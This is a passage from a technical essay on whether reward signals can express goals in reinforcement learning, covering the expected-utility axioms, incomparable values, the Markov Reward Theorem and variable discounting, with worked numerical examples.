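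The environment comes in only when policies are compared. A policy π and an environment together produce a gamble over histories of length n, written Dₙ^π. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if there is some length N such that

$$D_n^{\pi_1} \succsim D_n^{\pi_2} \quad \text{for all } n \ge N.$$

This covers both tasks with a deadline and tasks that never end. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time, provided it eventually settles. If it never settles, the goal leaves the two policies unranked. Bowling and colleagues compare cumulative rewards in the same way, so the reward leaves such policies unranked too.

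### The four axioms

Completeness means that the goal ranks every pair of gambles:

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{or} \quad B \succsim A.$$

Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies the completeness axiom, because indifference is a judgement about how the two compare, but someone who has no view does not. The axiom rules out goals that leave some outcomes uncompared, such as a hospital's aim of treating patients and advancing research if nobody there can say how much of one would make up for a loss of the other.

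Transitivity rules out cycles:

$$A \succsim B \ \text{ and } \ B \succsim C \ \Rightarrow \ A \succsim C.$$

Quite sensible rules can break it. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner prefers the quieter of two runs unless the other is more than five minutes faster. Run A takes 30 minutes at 70 decibels, run B takes 34 minutes at 65, and run C takes 38 minutes at 60. The owner prefers B to A and C to B, since the quieter run is only four minutes slower each time. But the owner also prefers A to C, because A is eight minutes faster. No three numbers can represent that. (Majority votes can cycle in the same way, as a later section explains.)

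Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. For any p strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that have the same bias. One yields an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both yield chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the bias, because the prizes differ only on heads. Independence here applies to mixing the chances of outcomes, not to mixing the outcomes themselves. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's tastes satisfy independence for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar.

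The independence axiom rules out some goals that give weight to the gamble itself. A parent with one toy and two children may be indifferent between giving it to Ann (A) and giving it to Ben (B), yet prefer tossing a coin to either. By independence, A ∼ B implies ½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½B = B, so preferring the coin toss violates the axiom. Limits on average risk and some kinds of risk aversion also violate it, and a later section covers them.

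Continuity means that there is always a break-even point:

$$A \succsim B \succsim C \ \Rightarrow \ pA + (1-p)C \sim B \ \text{ for some } p \in [0,1].$$

If someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there is some probability p at which a gamble that gives an apple with probability p, and chocolate otherwise, is as good to them as a certain banana. This rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a designer wants fast deliveries, but not at any risk to a child. Let A be a fast delivery, B a slow one and C an injured child. At p = 1 the gamble is certain to give A, which the designer prefers to B. At any lower p, even 0.999999999, the designer prefers B, so no p makes the two equal. The philosopher James Griffin calls this kind of priority "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Hardly anyone lives by it, since people accept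 a small risk of hurting someone when they drive across town for better bread, but it is understandable to want it from a machine.

### Why the axioms produce a utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a preference relation satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i).$$

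Each history has a number, and the expected value of that number ranks all gambles. To see why, take a best outcome b and a worst outcome w, such as the cup on the shelf and the cup in pieces.

1. A gamble between b and w is better the higher its chance of b. This follows from independence, because moving probability from w to b replaces something worse with something better and leaves the rest alone.
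2. By continuity, every outcome h is exactly as good as some gamble between b and w. By step 1, only one probability of b will do, and that probability is u(h). So u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.
3. By independence, one can replace each outcome in a gamble with the mixture of b and w that is exactly as good. A gamble that leads to each hᵢ with probability pᵢ is then as good as a single gamble that gives b with probability Σ pᵢu(hᵢ) and w otherwise.
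4. By step 1 again, the gamble with the larger sum is better.

Completeness makes all these comparisons possible, and transitivity links them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof that follows much the same steps. With infinitely many histories there may be no best or worst one, but we can take any two outcomes that aren't equally good and give the worse one utility 0 and the better one utility 1. If a broken cup has utility 0, the shelf has utility 1, and the shelf is as good as an 80% chance of something better with a broken cup otherwise, then the better thing has utility 1/0.8 = 1.25.

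In the robot example, the designer only has to assign a utility to the cup ending up on the table. She prefers the table for certain to a gamble with a 50% chance of the shelf and a 50% chance of a breakage, but she prefers the gamble when the chance of the shelf is 90%. Her break-even point, where she is indifferent between the two, is therefore somewhere between 50% and 90%. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so seven questions in all would locate the point to within one percentage point. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that runs a search of this kind. If the search ends at 70%, then u(table) = 0.7. The careful policy is then as good as an 85% chance of the shelf with a breakage otherwise, which is better than the 80% chance the bold policy offers.

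The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If U is any other utility for the same preferences, it has to agree at the break-even point, which gives

$$U(h) = u(h)\,U(b) + (1-u(h))\,U(w) = U(w) + \big[U(b)-U(w)\big]\,u(h).$$

So U is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If the shelf is worth 80 and a broken cup −20, the table must be worth 50, and the careful policy still has the higher expected utility, 65 to 60. Other changes can alter the goal even if they preserve the order of outcomes. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.49 and 0, and the bold policy then has the higher expected utility, 0.80 to 0.745.

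Ratios of differences are the same on every permitted scale. The difference between table and shelf is 3/7 of the difference between broken and table, whether the differences are 0.3 and 0.7 or 30 and 70. But calling one outcome twice as good as another is meaningless, and as Abel and Ho observe, a value such as 4.3 has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents. The free constant is added once to the utility of each whole history, whereas a constant added to the reward at every time step would add up to more over longer runs.

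In the special case where each history is judged only a success or a failure, every history is as good as b or as good as w, and expected utility is the probability of success. If a goal has more than two levels of success, the designer can still give the whole reward, u(h), at the end of the attempt, without discounting. Whether Markov rewards given at each step can add up to the same total depends on a fifth axiom, discussed in the next section.

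The converse of the theorem also holds, so any ranking of gambles by expected utility satisfies the four axioms. It satisfies independence, for instance, because adding (1 − p)u(C) to both sides of an inequality doesn't change which side is larger. A reward signal also ranks gambles by an expected value, that of the return, which assigns a number to each history. So if a goal breaks any of the axioms, no reward ranks all gambles as the goal does, even a reward that depends on the entire history.

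### Values that may not be comparable

People have doubted the completeness axiom from the start, as two quotations in McCarthy and colleagues show. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that the axiom was even a convenient idealisation. Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), thought all the axioms described people poorly but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

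This doubt is central to Abel and colleagues' case against treating the reward hypothesis as a dogma. A designer who writes down a Markov reward commits the agent to ranking every pair of experiences on a single scale, even a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Virtues such as happiness and justice have to be placed on that scale too. Abel and colleagues want designers to know which goals reward excludes and to be open to other languages for goals, but they don't propose giving up reward.

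*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* also argues, on biological grounds, that completeness fails for what it calls the terminal goal of living things. Evolution keeps producing organisms for different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and no single scale ranks them. This is less of a problem for the hypothesis than a person with incomparable values, because that person plainly has goals, while a process that ranks nothing may have none.

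Bowling and colleagues and Abel and colleagues both cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, but she draws finer distinctions than they do. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, she calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures their value, and incomparable if no comparison holds between them in a given respect. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as incomparable, but Chang uses that pair to show that values without a common unit can still be comparable, since justice might be better than mercy at promoting a secure and legitimate state. Things can only be compared in some respect, and a designer's purpose often supplies one. The designer also has to rank particular histories rather than abstract virtues, and Chang argues that particular cases can be comparable even when the values behind them are not.

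That removes some of the difficulty, but a utility needs more than comparable outcomes. The proof above obtains a unit of measurement from the ranking of gambles. Anyone who thinks two outcomes are comparable but have no common unit must either deny that there is an exact break-even probability or decline to rank some of the gambles. Chang therefore says that incommensurability undermines expected utility theory.

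The standard argument for gaps in a ranking uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the careers aren't equally good either. A single utility can't reproduce this pattern, because if neither career has a higher number, the numbers are equal, and any improvement to one career would then make its number higher.

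Philosophers disagree about what the example shows. One career may be better, and the person may not know enough to tell. "Better" may be vague in the way "bald" is, as John Broome argues. Chang thinks that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. *The case for comparability*, by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, argues from how comparative words work in natural language that one of two such options is always at least as good as the other. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers the arguments in that paper that assume a good thing is always better than one that isn't good.

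Of these diagnoses, ignorance is the easiest for a reward designer to handle, because she can average over the possibilities. Vagueness leaves her without a definite number, and a single utility cannot represent parity. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", a person can still lack a preference between two things.

Aumann's alternative was to drop the axiom. Later work replaces the single utility with a set 𝒰 of them, and ranks one gamble at least as high as another only when every member of the set does:

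$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B) \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

Suppose one utility gives the lawyer 6, the better-paid lawyer 7 and the clarinettist 4, and another gives them 4, 5 and 8. Both utilities rank the better-paid lawyer above the lawyer, but they rank the clarinettist differently, so the clarinettist stays unranked against either lawyer, as in Raz's example. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that a set of utilities can represent incomplete preferences in this way for a wide class of gambles. McCarthy and colleagues show that independence and a suitable form of continuity are enough for such a set to exist whenever the space of gambles has countable dimension. Finite sets of observations and actions allow only countably many finite histories, so this result covers the goals that Bowling and colleagues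 consider, without requiring completeness.

An agent with a set of utilities still has to act when they disagree. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes Chang's proposal that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. This is reasonable for rare and important decisions but impractical for a robot that faces a hard choice every second. The designer could instead average the utilities, giving each some positive weight. If one option is at least as good as another on every utility and better on some, it also has the higher average, so the agent never picks an option that the designer considers worse than another available one. With equal weights, though, the better-paid lawyer and the clarinettist tie at 6, and even a tiny change in the weights decides between them, although nothing in the goal justifies that choice. A single reward can therefore be enough for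 choosing well, but it can't rank all behaviour exactly as an incomplete goal does. If the reward hypothesis requires an exact match between the two rankings, it is false for such goals.

### People who break the axioms

The other objection comes from experiments. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices, usually presented as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
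| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take option 1 in the first choice and option 2 in the second. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million implies that

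$$u_1 > 0.89\,u_1 + 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0.$$

Taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the second choice implies that

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1.$$

No utilities satisfy both. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a simpler case in 1979. Of the people they asked, 80% preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires anyone who prefers the 3,000 option in the first to prefer it in the second.

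Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. A chess player who blunders still wants to win, so the blunder doesn't show that reward can't capture the player's goal. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, took a similar view of his own choices. When Allais gave him the problem, he made the pair of choices that expected utility theory rules out, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. But not everyone who reflects agrees with Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. Bowling and colleagues assume, without argument, that people can express every goal rationally.

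One could also defend the choices by describing the outcomes more finely. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than ending up with nothing after a long shot, and if these are two outcomes with two utilities, the contradiction disappears. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies this approach to preferences that depend on what would have happened under another decision. Such preferences can break the axioms when they rank only what actually happened, and satisfy them when each outcome also records the alternatives. Treating "Ben gets it after a fair toss" as a separate outcome would likewise make the parent's choice about the toy consistent with the axioms. But if we define a new outcome for every choice that seems to violate the axioms, they no longer exclude anything. Recording the alternatives is also difficult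 in practice, because an agent's history may contain an offer it refused but usually not what that offer would have led to.

The reply by Bowling and colleagues works best when someone can state the goal outright, as with winning at chess, and much less well when a system has to infer the goal from people's choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that, realistically, choices are all that anyone can observe. Suppose a system watches someone answer Kahneman and Tversky's two questions in the common way, and sets the utility of nothing at 0 and of 4,000 pounds at 1. The first answer implies that 3,000 pounds has a utility above 0.8, and the second implies that it is below 0.8. If the system settles on 0.85, it will choose a certain 3,000 pounds for the person over an 82% chance of 4,000, but if it settles on 0.75, it will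 take the gamble.

To decide which answer expresses the goal and which is a mistake, the system needs a theory of how people err, and it can't get one from their choices alone. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Asking people directly doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the question used to set a utility asks them to compare a certain outcome with a gamble, and Allais and Kahneman and Tversky found that people's choices in such comparisons can violate expected utility. If the robot's designer gives extra weight to certainty, her break-even point of 70% for the cup on the table is too high. If the right figure is below 60%, she should prefer the bold policy.

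## From a utility to a reward at each step

A utility assigns one number to a whole history, but a reinforcement-learning agent receives a number at every step. A designer can give the whole utility as a reward at the end of an attempt, but the agent gets no signal until then, and some tasks never end. The alternative is to divide the utility among the steps. This is always possible if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom.

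### Paying for the change in utility

Suppose the agent's history so far is h and it then takes a step t, which consists of one observation and one action. Write h·t for the longer history, and pay the agent the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Over a whole run, the intermediate utilities cancel, so the undiscounted total is the utility of the full history minus that of the empty history ε. The empty history's utility is the same for every run, so expected return ranks behaviour exactly as expected utility does. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four classical axioms are therefore enough to make the reward hypothesis true, as long as the reward may depend on the entire past.

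This works well for the robot with the cup. If the cup is worth 0.7 on the table, 1 on the shelf and 0 in pieces, then moving it from the table to the shelf gives a reward of 0.3, and knocking it off the table and breaking it gives a reward of −0.7. Each reward depends only on the cup's state before and after the step.

In general, though, this result has little practical use. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are 40 possible steps and about 10¹⁶ histories of ten steps. The four axioms don't connect the utility of one history to that of another, so the designer would have to value each one separately, and the formula would only turn that enormous list of utilities into an enormous list of rewards. The agent would also have to remember its whole history to know what it was being rewarded for. A Markov reward for the same task needs at most 40 rewards and 40 discount factors.

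### How a first step may change a preference

To find out when a Markov reward exists, it helps to put the new step at the front of a history instead of the end. Let t·A be the gamble in which step t comes first and the gamble A follows. A Markov reward pays r(t) for the first step whatever comes later, so r(t) makes no difference to the comparison between t·A and t·B. Discounting then multiplies everything after the first step by some factor γ(t). So for every A and B,

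$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Putting t first may weaken the preference between A and B, but it has to weaken every preference by the same factor.

This condition mentions utilities, and an axiom about goals should mention only preferences. Bowling and colleagues get around this by moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t). Each side is then the expected utility of a gamble, and the condition becomes

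$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

They call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. Each step can have its own γ(t) between 0 and 1.

A coin toss decides whether you see a good film or a bad one, and the cinema will show ten minutes of advertisements before one of the two. If γ(t) = 1, the axiom implies that you shouldn't care which film the advertisements precede. Someone who thinks advertisements spoil a good film more than a bad one violates the axiom with γ(t) = 1, but may still satisfy it with γ(t) = 0.9, if the advertisements reduce the difference in utility between any two films by 10%.

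### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies the four classical axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that expected utility ranks all gambles, u(ε) = 0, and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The proof starts from the utility u that the classical axioms supply, which is unique except for its scale and an added constant. We choose the constant so that u(ε) = 0 and define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Setting A = h and B = ε in the condition on differences gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula. Conversely, if u has this form, then r(t) cancels out of u(t·A) − u(t·B) and the axiom follows.

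Applying the formula again and again gives the utility of a whole history:

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3 \cdots) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \cdots$$

This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount can differ from step to step. Under the theorem, the preferences determine γ, although people who build reinforcement-learning systems often treat it as a setting to adjust until training works.

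They also determine the reward, up to a positive scale factor. A designer can double all the rewards but can't add 1 to each of them, because setting u(ε) = 0 fixes the additive constant. A positive r(t) means that step t alone is better than no step. So the theorem assumes that the designer can compare runs of different lengths, including a run with no steps, and many designers will never have considered such comparisons.

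In the revised version of their paper, Bowling and colleagues link to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4.

### Reading the reward and the discount off preferences

Suppose a designer's preferences give u(t) = 2, u(h) = 10 and u(t·h) = 11. Then r(t) = 2, and since 11 = 2 + γ(t) × 10, γ(t) = 0.9. The same r(t) and γ(t) must apply whatever history follows t, so if another history k has a utility of 5, t·k must have a utility of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. If the designer values t·k at 8, no Markov reward fits the goal.

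Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for every possible step. It places each step t on the utility scale, and also the history in which t happens twice in a row. Then r(t) = u(t) and

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1.$$

In the example, u(t·t) is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and 3.8/2 − 1 is 0.9 again. The division fails when u(t) = 0, as would be the case for nearly every move in chess. One then needs another history h with nonzero utility, and γ(t) = u(t·h)/u(h).

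The number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, which is fine for a small grid world. But a black-and-white camera with 100 × 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, too many for anyone to answer questions about each one. The discount is also sensitive to small errors. If the designer sets u(t·t) to 3.9 instead of 3.8, γ(t) rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and the value of receiving 1 per step forever doubles from 10 to 20. Pitis (2019) gives a milder example in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, where raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless income by more than 10%.

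### A goal that breaks the axiom

Someone likes apples and bananas equally but gets bored eating the same fruit twice. One fruit of either kind is worth 1, an apple followed by a banana is worth 2, and two apples are worth 1.5.

Let t be eating an apple, so that r(t) = 1. An apple followed by a banana has utility 2, so 2 = 1 + γ(t) × 1 and γ(t) = 1. Two apples have utility 1.5, so 1.5 = 1 + γ(t) × 1 and γ(t) = 0.5. These values contradict each other. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the two fruits are equally good on their own, so the formula makes them equally good after an apple whatever γ(t) is. But after an apple, this person prefers the banana. The two-state example in the next section, where the right action in one state depends on the action in the other, also breaks this axiom.

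There is nothing odd about wanting some variety, so many ordinary goals will violate temporal γ-indifference. Fortunately it's easy to fix. Record the last fruit in the state, and let the reward depend on it:

| Last fruit eaten | Reward for an apple | Reward for a banana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Apple | 0.5 | 1 |
| Banana | 1 | 0.5 |

With γ = 1, an apple and then a banana now add up to 2, and two apples add up to 1.5. The reward is Markov again because "an apple after an apple" and "an apple after a banana" are now different steps.

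The axiom as stated covers every sequence of steps, including some that make no sense with the larger state, such as a banana followed at once by "an apple after an apple". Bowling and colleagues suggest a variant restricted to sequences that fit together. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, include this restriction from the start by comparing only futures that begin in the state where the first step ends.

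### How much memory is enough

Rewards that depend on the past can generally be made Markov by adding memory to the state. If the state recorded the whole history, every reward would be Markov. But that would again make the result trivial, so the important question is how little memory is enough.

Pitis describes how to find the smallest memory that works. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same place and the goal's ranking of all future plans is the same after both. For the fruit eater, all histories that end with an apple form one state, all that end with a banana form another, and the empty history is a third.

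Some goals need unlimited memory even in a tiny world. If the person wants to have eaten as many apples as bananas by the end, the state has to record the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. Reward machines, covered in a later section, keep just enough memory to make a reward Markov (*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, 2025). That memory is finite, so they cannot count how often the agent has reached a state (*Reward Machines*, 2020).

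Animals carry some of the memory in their bodies. Water is worth more to an animal that hasn't drunk all day, but the animal doesn't have to remember the day, because its thirst reflects how long it has gone without water. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* doubts that scalar reward can represent biological goals, but accepts that the state can include priorities that shift with context, such as thirst.

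### Why the discount has to vary

Most reinforcement-learning systems use the same γ for every step, which is a problem if steps take different amounts of time. For a robot that discounts by 1% an hour, an eight-hour charging step should have γ = 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, while a one-minute step should have γ of about 0.9998.

Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount is too narrow even when all steps are alike. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and it can jump down one level at a time but never climb up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the high path 50. Four routes with jumps also have utilities. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four routes give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the low path. This reversal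 happens for every fixed γ below 1, although the original utilities satisfy all of Pitis's axioms for rational planning.

A fixed discount can still produce the right best policy. Let U\*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and U\*(s′) the utility of behaving optimally from the next state s′. Pitis shows that for any γ below 1, the reward

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$$

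makes the truly optimal policy optimal and gives it the right value. But it may rank other policies wrongly, as on the cliff, and to write it down one must already know U\*. So a fixed discount is enough for the optimality reading of the hypothesis, but it can fail the ranking reading.

Pitis also allows discounts above 1, provided that the far future eventually counts for less. Putting on glasses before a film widens the difference between a good film and a bad one, so that step might have a γ of 1.5. The traditional objection is that a step with γ above 1, if repeated endlessly, would magnify differences without limit. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated endlessly, such as an opening move in chess. Bowling and colleagues keep γ(t) between 0 and 1.

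### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar formula from an axiom that is easier to judge. Memorylessness requires only that putting a step in front never changes the order of what follows:

$$A \succsim B \iff t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B.$$

For gambles, this condition is almost equivalent to requiring every preference to shrink by the same factor, though it seems weaker. If t never changes the order, then u(t·h), as a function of h, is another utility for the same preferences. Two utilities for the same preferences can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, so u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is the multiple and r(t) is the constant.

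Their second axiom, additivity, is stronger. It makes every m(t) equal to 1, so the utility is a plain sum of rewards. If each part of a day improves, then so does the whole day. This fails for someone whose lunch affects the evening. Suppose a long lunch with wine is worth 2 in itself but leaves the person so sleepy that anything afterwards is worth a tenth of its usual value, while a sandwich is worth 1 and has no such effect. A concert is usually worth 10 and a film 8. The person prefers the wine to the sandwich and, after either lunch, the concert to the film. Yet the wine and the concert together are worth 2 + 1 = 3, while the sandwich and the film are worth 1 + 8 = 9. These preferences are memoryless and satisfy temporal γ-indifference, with γ = 0.1 for the wine, but they aren't additive.

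Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that ending the run at random can imitate a discount while keeping the plain sum of rewards. A 10% chance of stopping after each step has the same effect on expected return as γ = 0.9, but it changes the task rather than the goal.

Their third axiom covers goals that depend only on where a run begins and ends, such as winning at tennis. It doesn't cover winning at gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine. The utility of a run is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is some function of the state, s is the first state and s′ is the last. The robot with the cup earned its rewards this way.

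Temporal γ-indifference generalises the first two axioms. Bowling and colleagues prove that, under the classical axioms, it is equivalent to additivity when every γ(t) is 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any non-negative number. The second equivalence fails when γ(t) = 0. Nothing after such a step matters, so t·A and t·B are equally good even if A is better than B, which violates memorylessness as stated. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) fixes this by allowing terminal events, after which all futures are equally good.

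Human impatience often violates memorylessness. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would take $110 in 101 days over $100 in 100 days. Adding the same 100-day wait to both options reverses their preference. A non-negative discount can't do this, because multiplying the difference in value between the options by a non-negative number can't reverse its sign.

### Tasks that never end

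The theorem assigns utilities to finite histories. For a task that never ends, Bowling and colleagues compare the expected returns of two policies after n steps,

$$V_n^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\gamma(t_j)\Big)\, r(t_i)\right],$$

by the rule they use for goals: the policy that is eventually always at least level ranks at least as high. The two rankings therefore agree.

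This formula covers the usual kinds of task. If γ(t) is 0 at the last step of an episode, later rewards have no weight, as when a chess game is over. A constant γ below 1 gives the discounted return. If γ(t) is always 1, the formula gives a running total, and the policy with the higher average reward per step eventually has the larger total. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step, while another earns 0.9 per step plus a bonus of 100 at the start. The second is ahead until step 1,000, when the totals are equal, and behind after that, so the first ranks higher.

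The rule also separates policies that the usual criteria treat as equal. If two policies both earn 1 per step and one also gets a bonus of 5 at the start, their long-run averages are equal, but the one with the bonus is always ahead. The same can happen with discounting. With γ = 0.5, a policy that earns 1 at once and nothing later has a return of 1, and so does a policy that earns 0.5 at every step forever. But after any finite number of steps the second is still short of 1, so the rule ranks the first strictly higher, though most people would call them a tie.

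Abel and Ho describe the rule as a natural choice, but only one of several. Pitis instead requires that if you follow one policy for n steps and then switch to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows. The distant future must therefore matter less and less, so the condition excludes average reward, under which the first n steps don't matter, however large n is.

### Whose observations count

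Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to designers who see more than the agent by replacing the agent's histories with the designer's. If the designer's preferences over these histories satisfy the five axioms, there is a Markov reward that depends on the designer's latest observation. The designer multiplies each reward by the discounts so far and sends the result to the agent, which only has to add up what it receives.

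A reward can then be Markov given what the designer knows, but not given the agent's state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee only when someone has asked for it. Suppose requested coffee earns 1, unrequested coffee earns 0, and making a cup subtracts 0.3 either way. The designer keeps track of requests, but the robot's state doesn't include them. If people have asked half the time, making coffee earns 0.2 on average, so the robot learns to make it every time. If they have asked a fifth of the time, making coffee loses 0.1 on average, so the robot learns never to make it.

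The reward expresses the designer's goal perfectly in both cases, but the robot can't act on it unless its state includes the request. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* presents algorithms that let an agent learn what to add to its state. The designer's discounting causes a similar difficulty. With γ = 0.9, the reward for the same event is less than 1% as large at step 50 as at step 1, so the agent needs a clock to interpret it. Sending the reward and the discount separately, an alternative Bowling and colleagues mention, would avoid this.

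### Changing the axioms

Two papers from 2025 adapt the theorem to other kinds of goal. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity, the axiom that rules out absolute priorities. The formula for u(t·h) keeps the same form, but the reward becomes a list of numbers and the discount becomes a matrix. The agent compares two lists by their first entries and uses later entries only to break ties. The designer who wants fast deliveries but no risk to a child needs only two entries, the first for safety and the second for speed. A utility can therefore be split into a reward at each step even when it isn't a single number.

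*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives the condition under which an ordinary reward with one fixed discount can express a goal that depends on a running total c. The condition is another version of the fifth axiom. When the total shrinks from c to γc, the difference u(c) − u(0) must shrink by the same factor α for every c. This holds for u(c) = c², with α = γ². It fails for someone who wants to collect as much as possible up to 10 and doesn't care about anything beyond. With γ = 0.9, going from 10 to 9 reduces this person's utility by a tenth, but going from 20 to 18 doesn't change it.

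In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) objects to starting from a ranking of finished histories. Pitis argues that people often judge a history partly by what could have happened, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to satisfy the axioms. A drunk driver who gets home safely has the same outcome as a sober one, but few people would call the two trips equally good. Pitis therefore ranks prospects, each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from there, before any of the risks are resolved.

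The driving case is weaker than it looks, because a policy of driving drunk risks crashes and so ranks below driving sober even if all safe arrivals have the same utility. Ranking prospects also has a drawback, as Pitis concedes in the 2019 paper, because an agent only chooses between prospects that start from the same state. This makes it hard to find out how the agent ranks prospects that start from different states.

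The 2023 paper also shows that adding two goals that each satisfy all five axioms can produce one that has no Markov reward. Each day an agent either works or plays. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, because the agent hardly cares about future play. When the two utilities are added, a day of play before a day of work reduces the value of the work from 0.3 to 0.27, a factor of 0.9. A day of play before another day of play reduces the value of the second day from 0.5 to 0.25, a factor of 0.5, so no single γ for the first day fits both cases.

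| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent weighs work and play again each morning, it will make the same plan every day, never work, and end up with the worst result in the table. If the two goals had the same discount, the designer could add their rewards and avoid this problem.

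Memory also fixes this problem, and the agent needs to store only one extra number for each goal. After the first day, the agent multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. On the second morning, working forever is worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. The drawback is that the agent must follow the first day's preferences on every later day. Pitis finds this hard to justify when the days stand for generations of people, and proposes letting the influence of earlier preferences fade.

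## Goals stated as a set of acceptable policies

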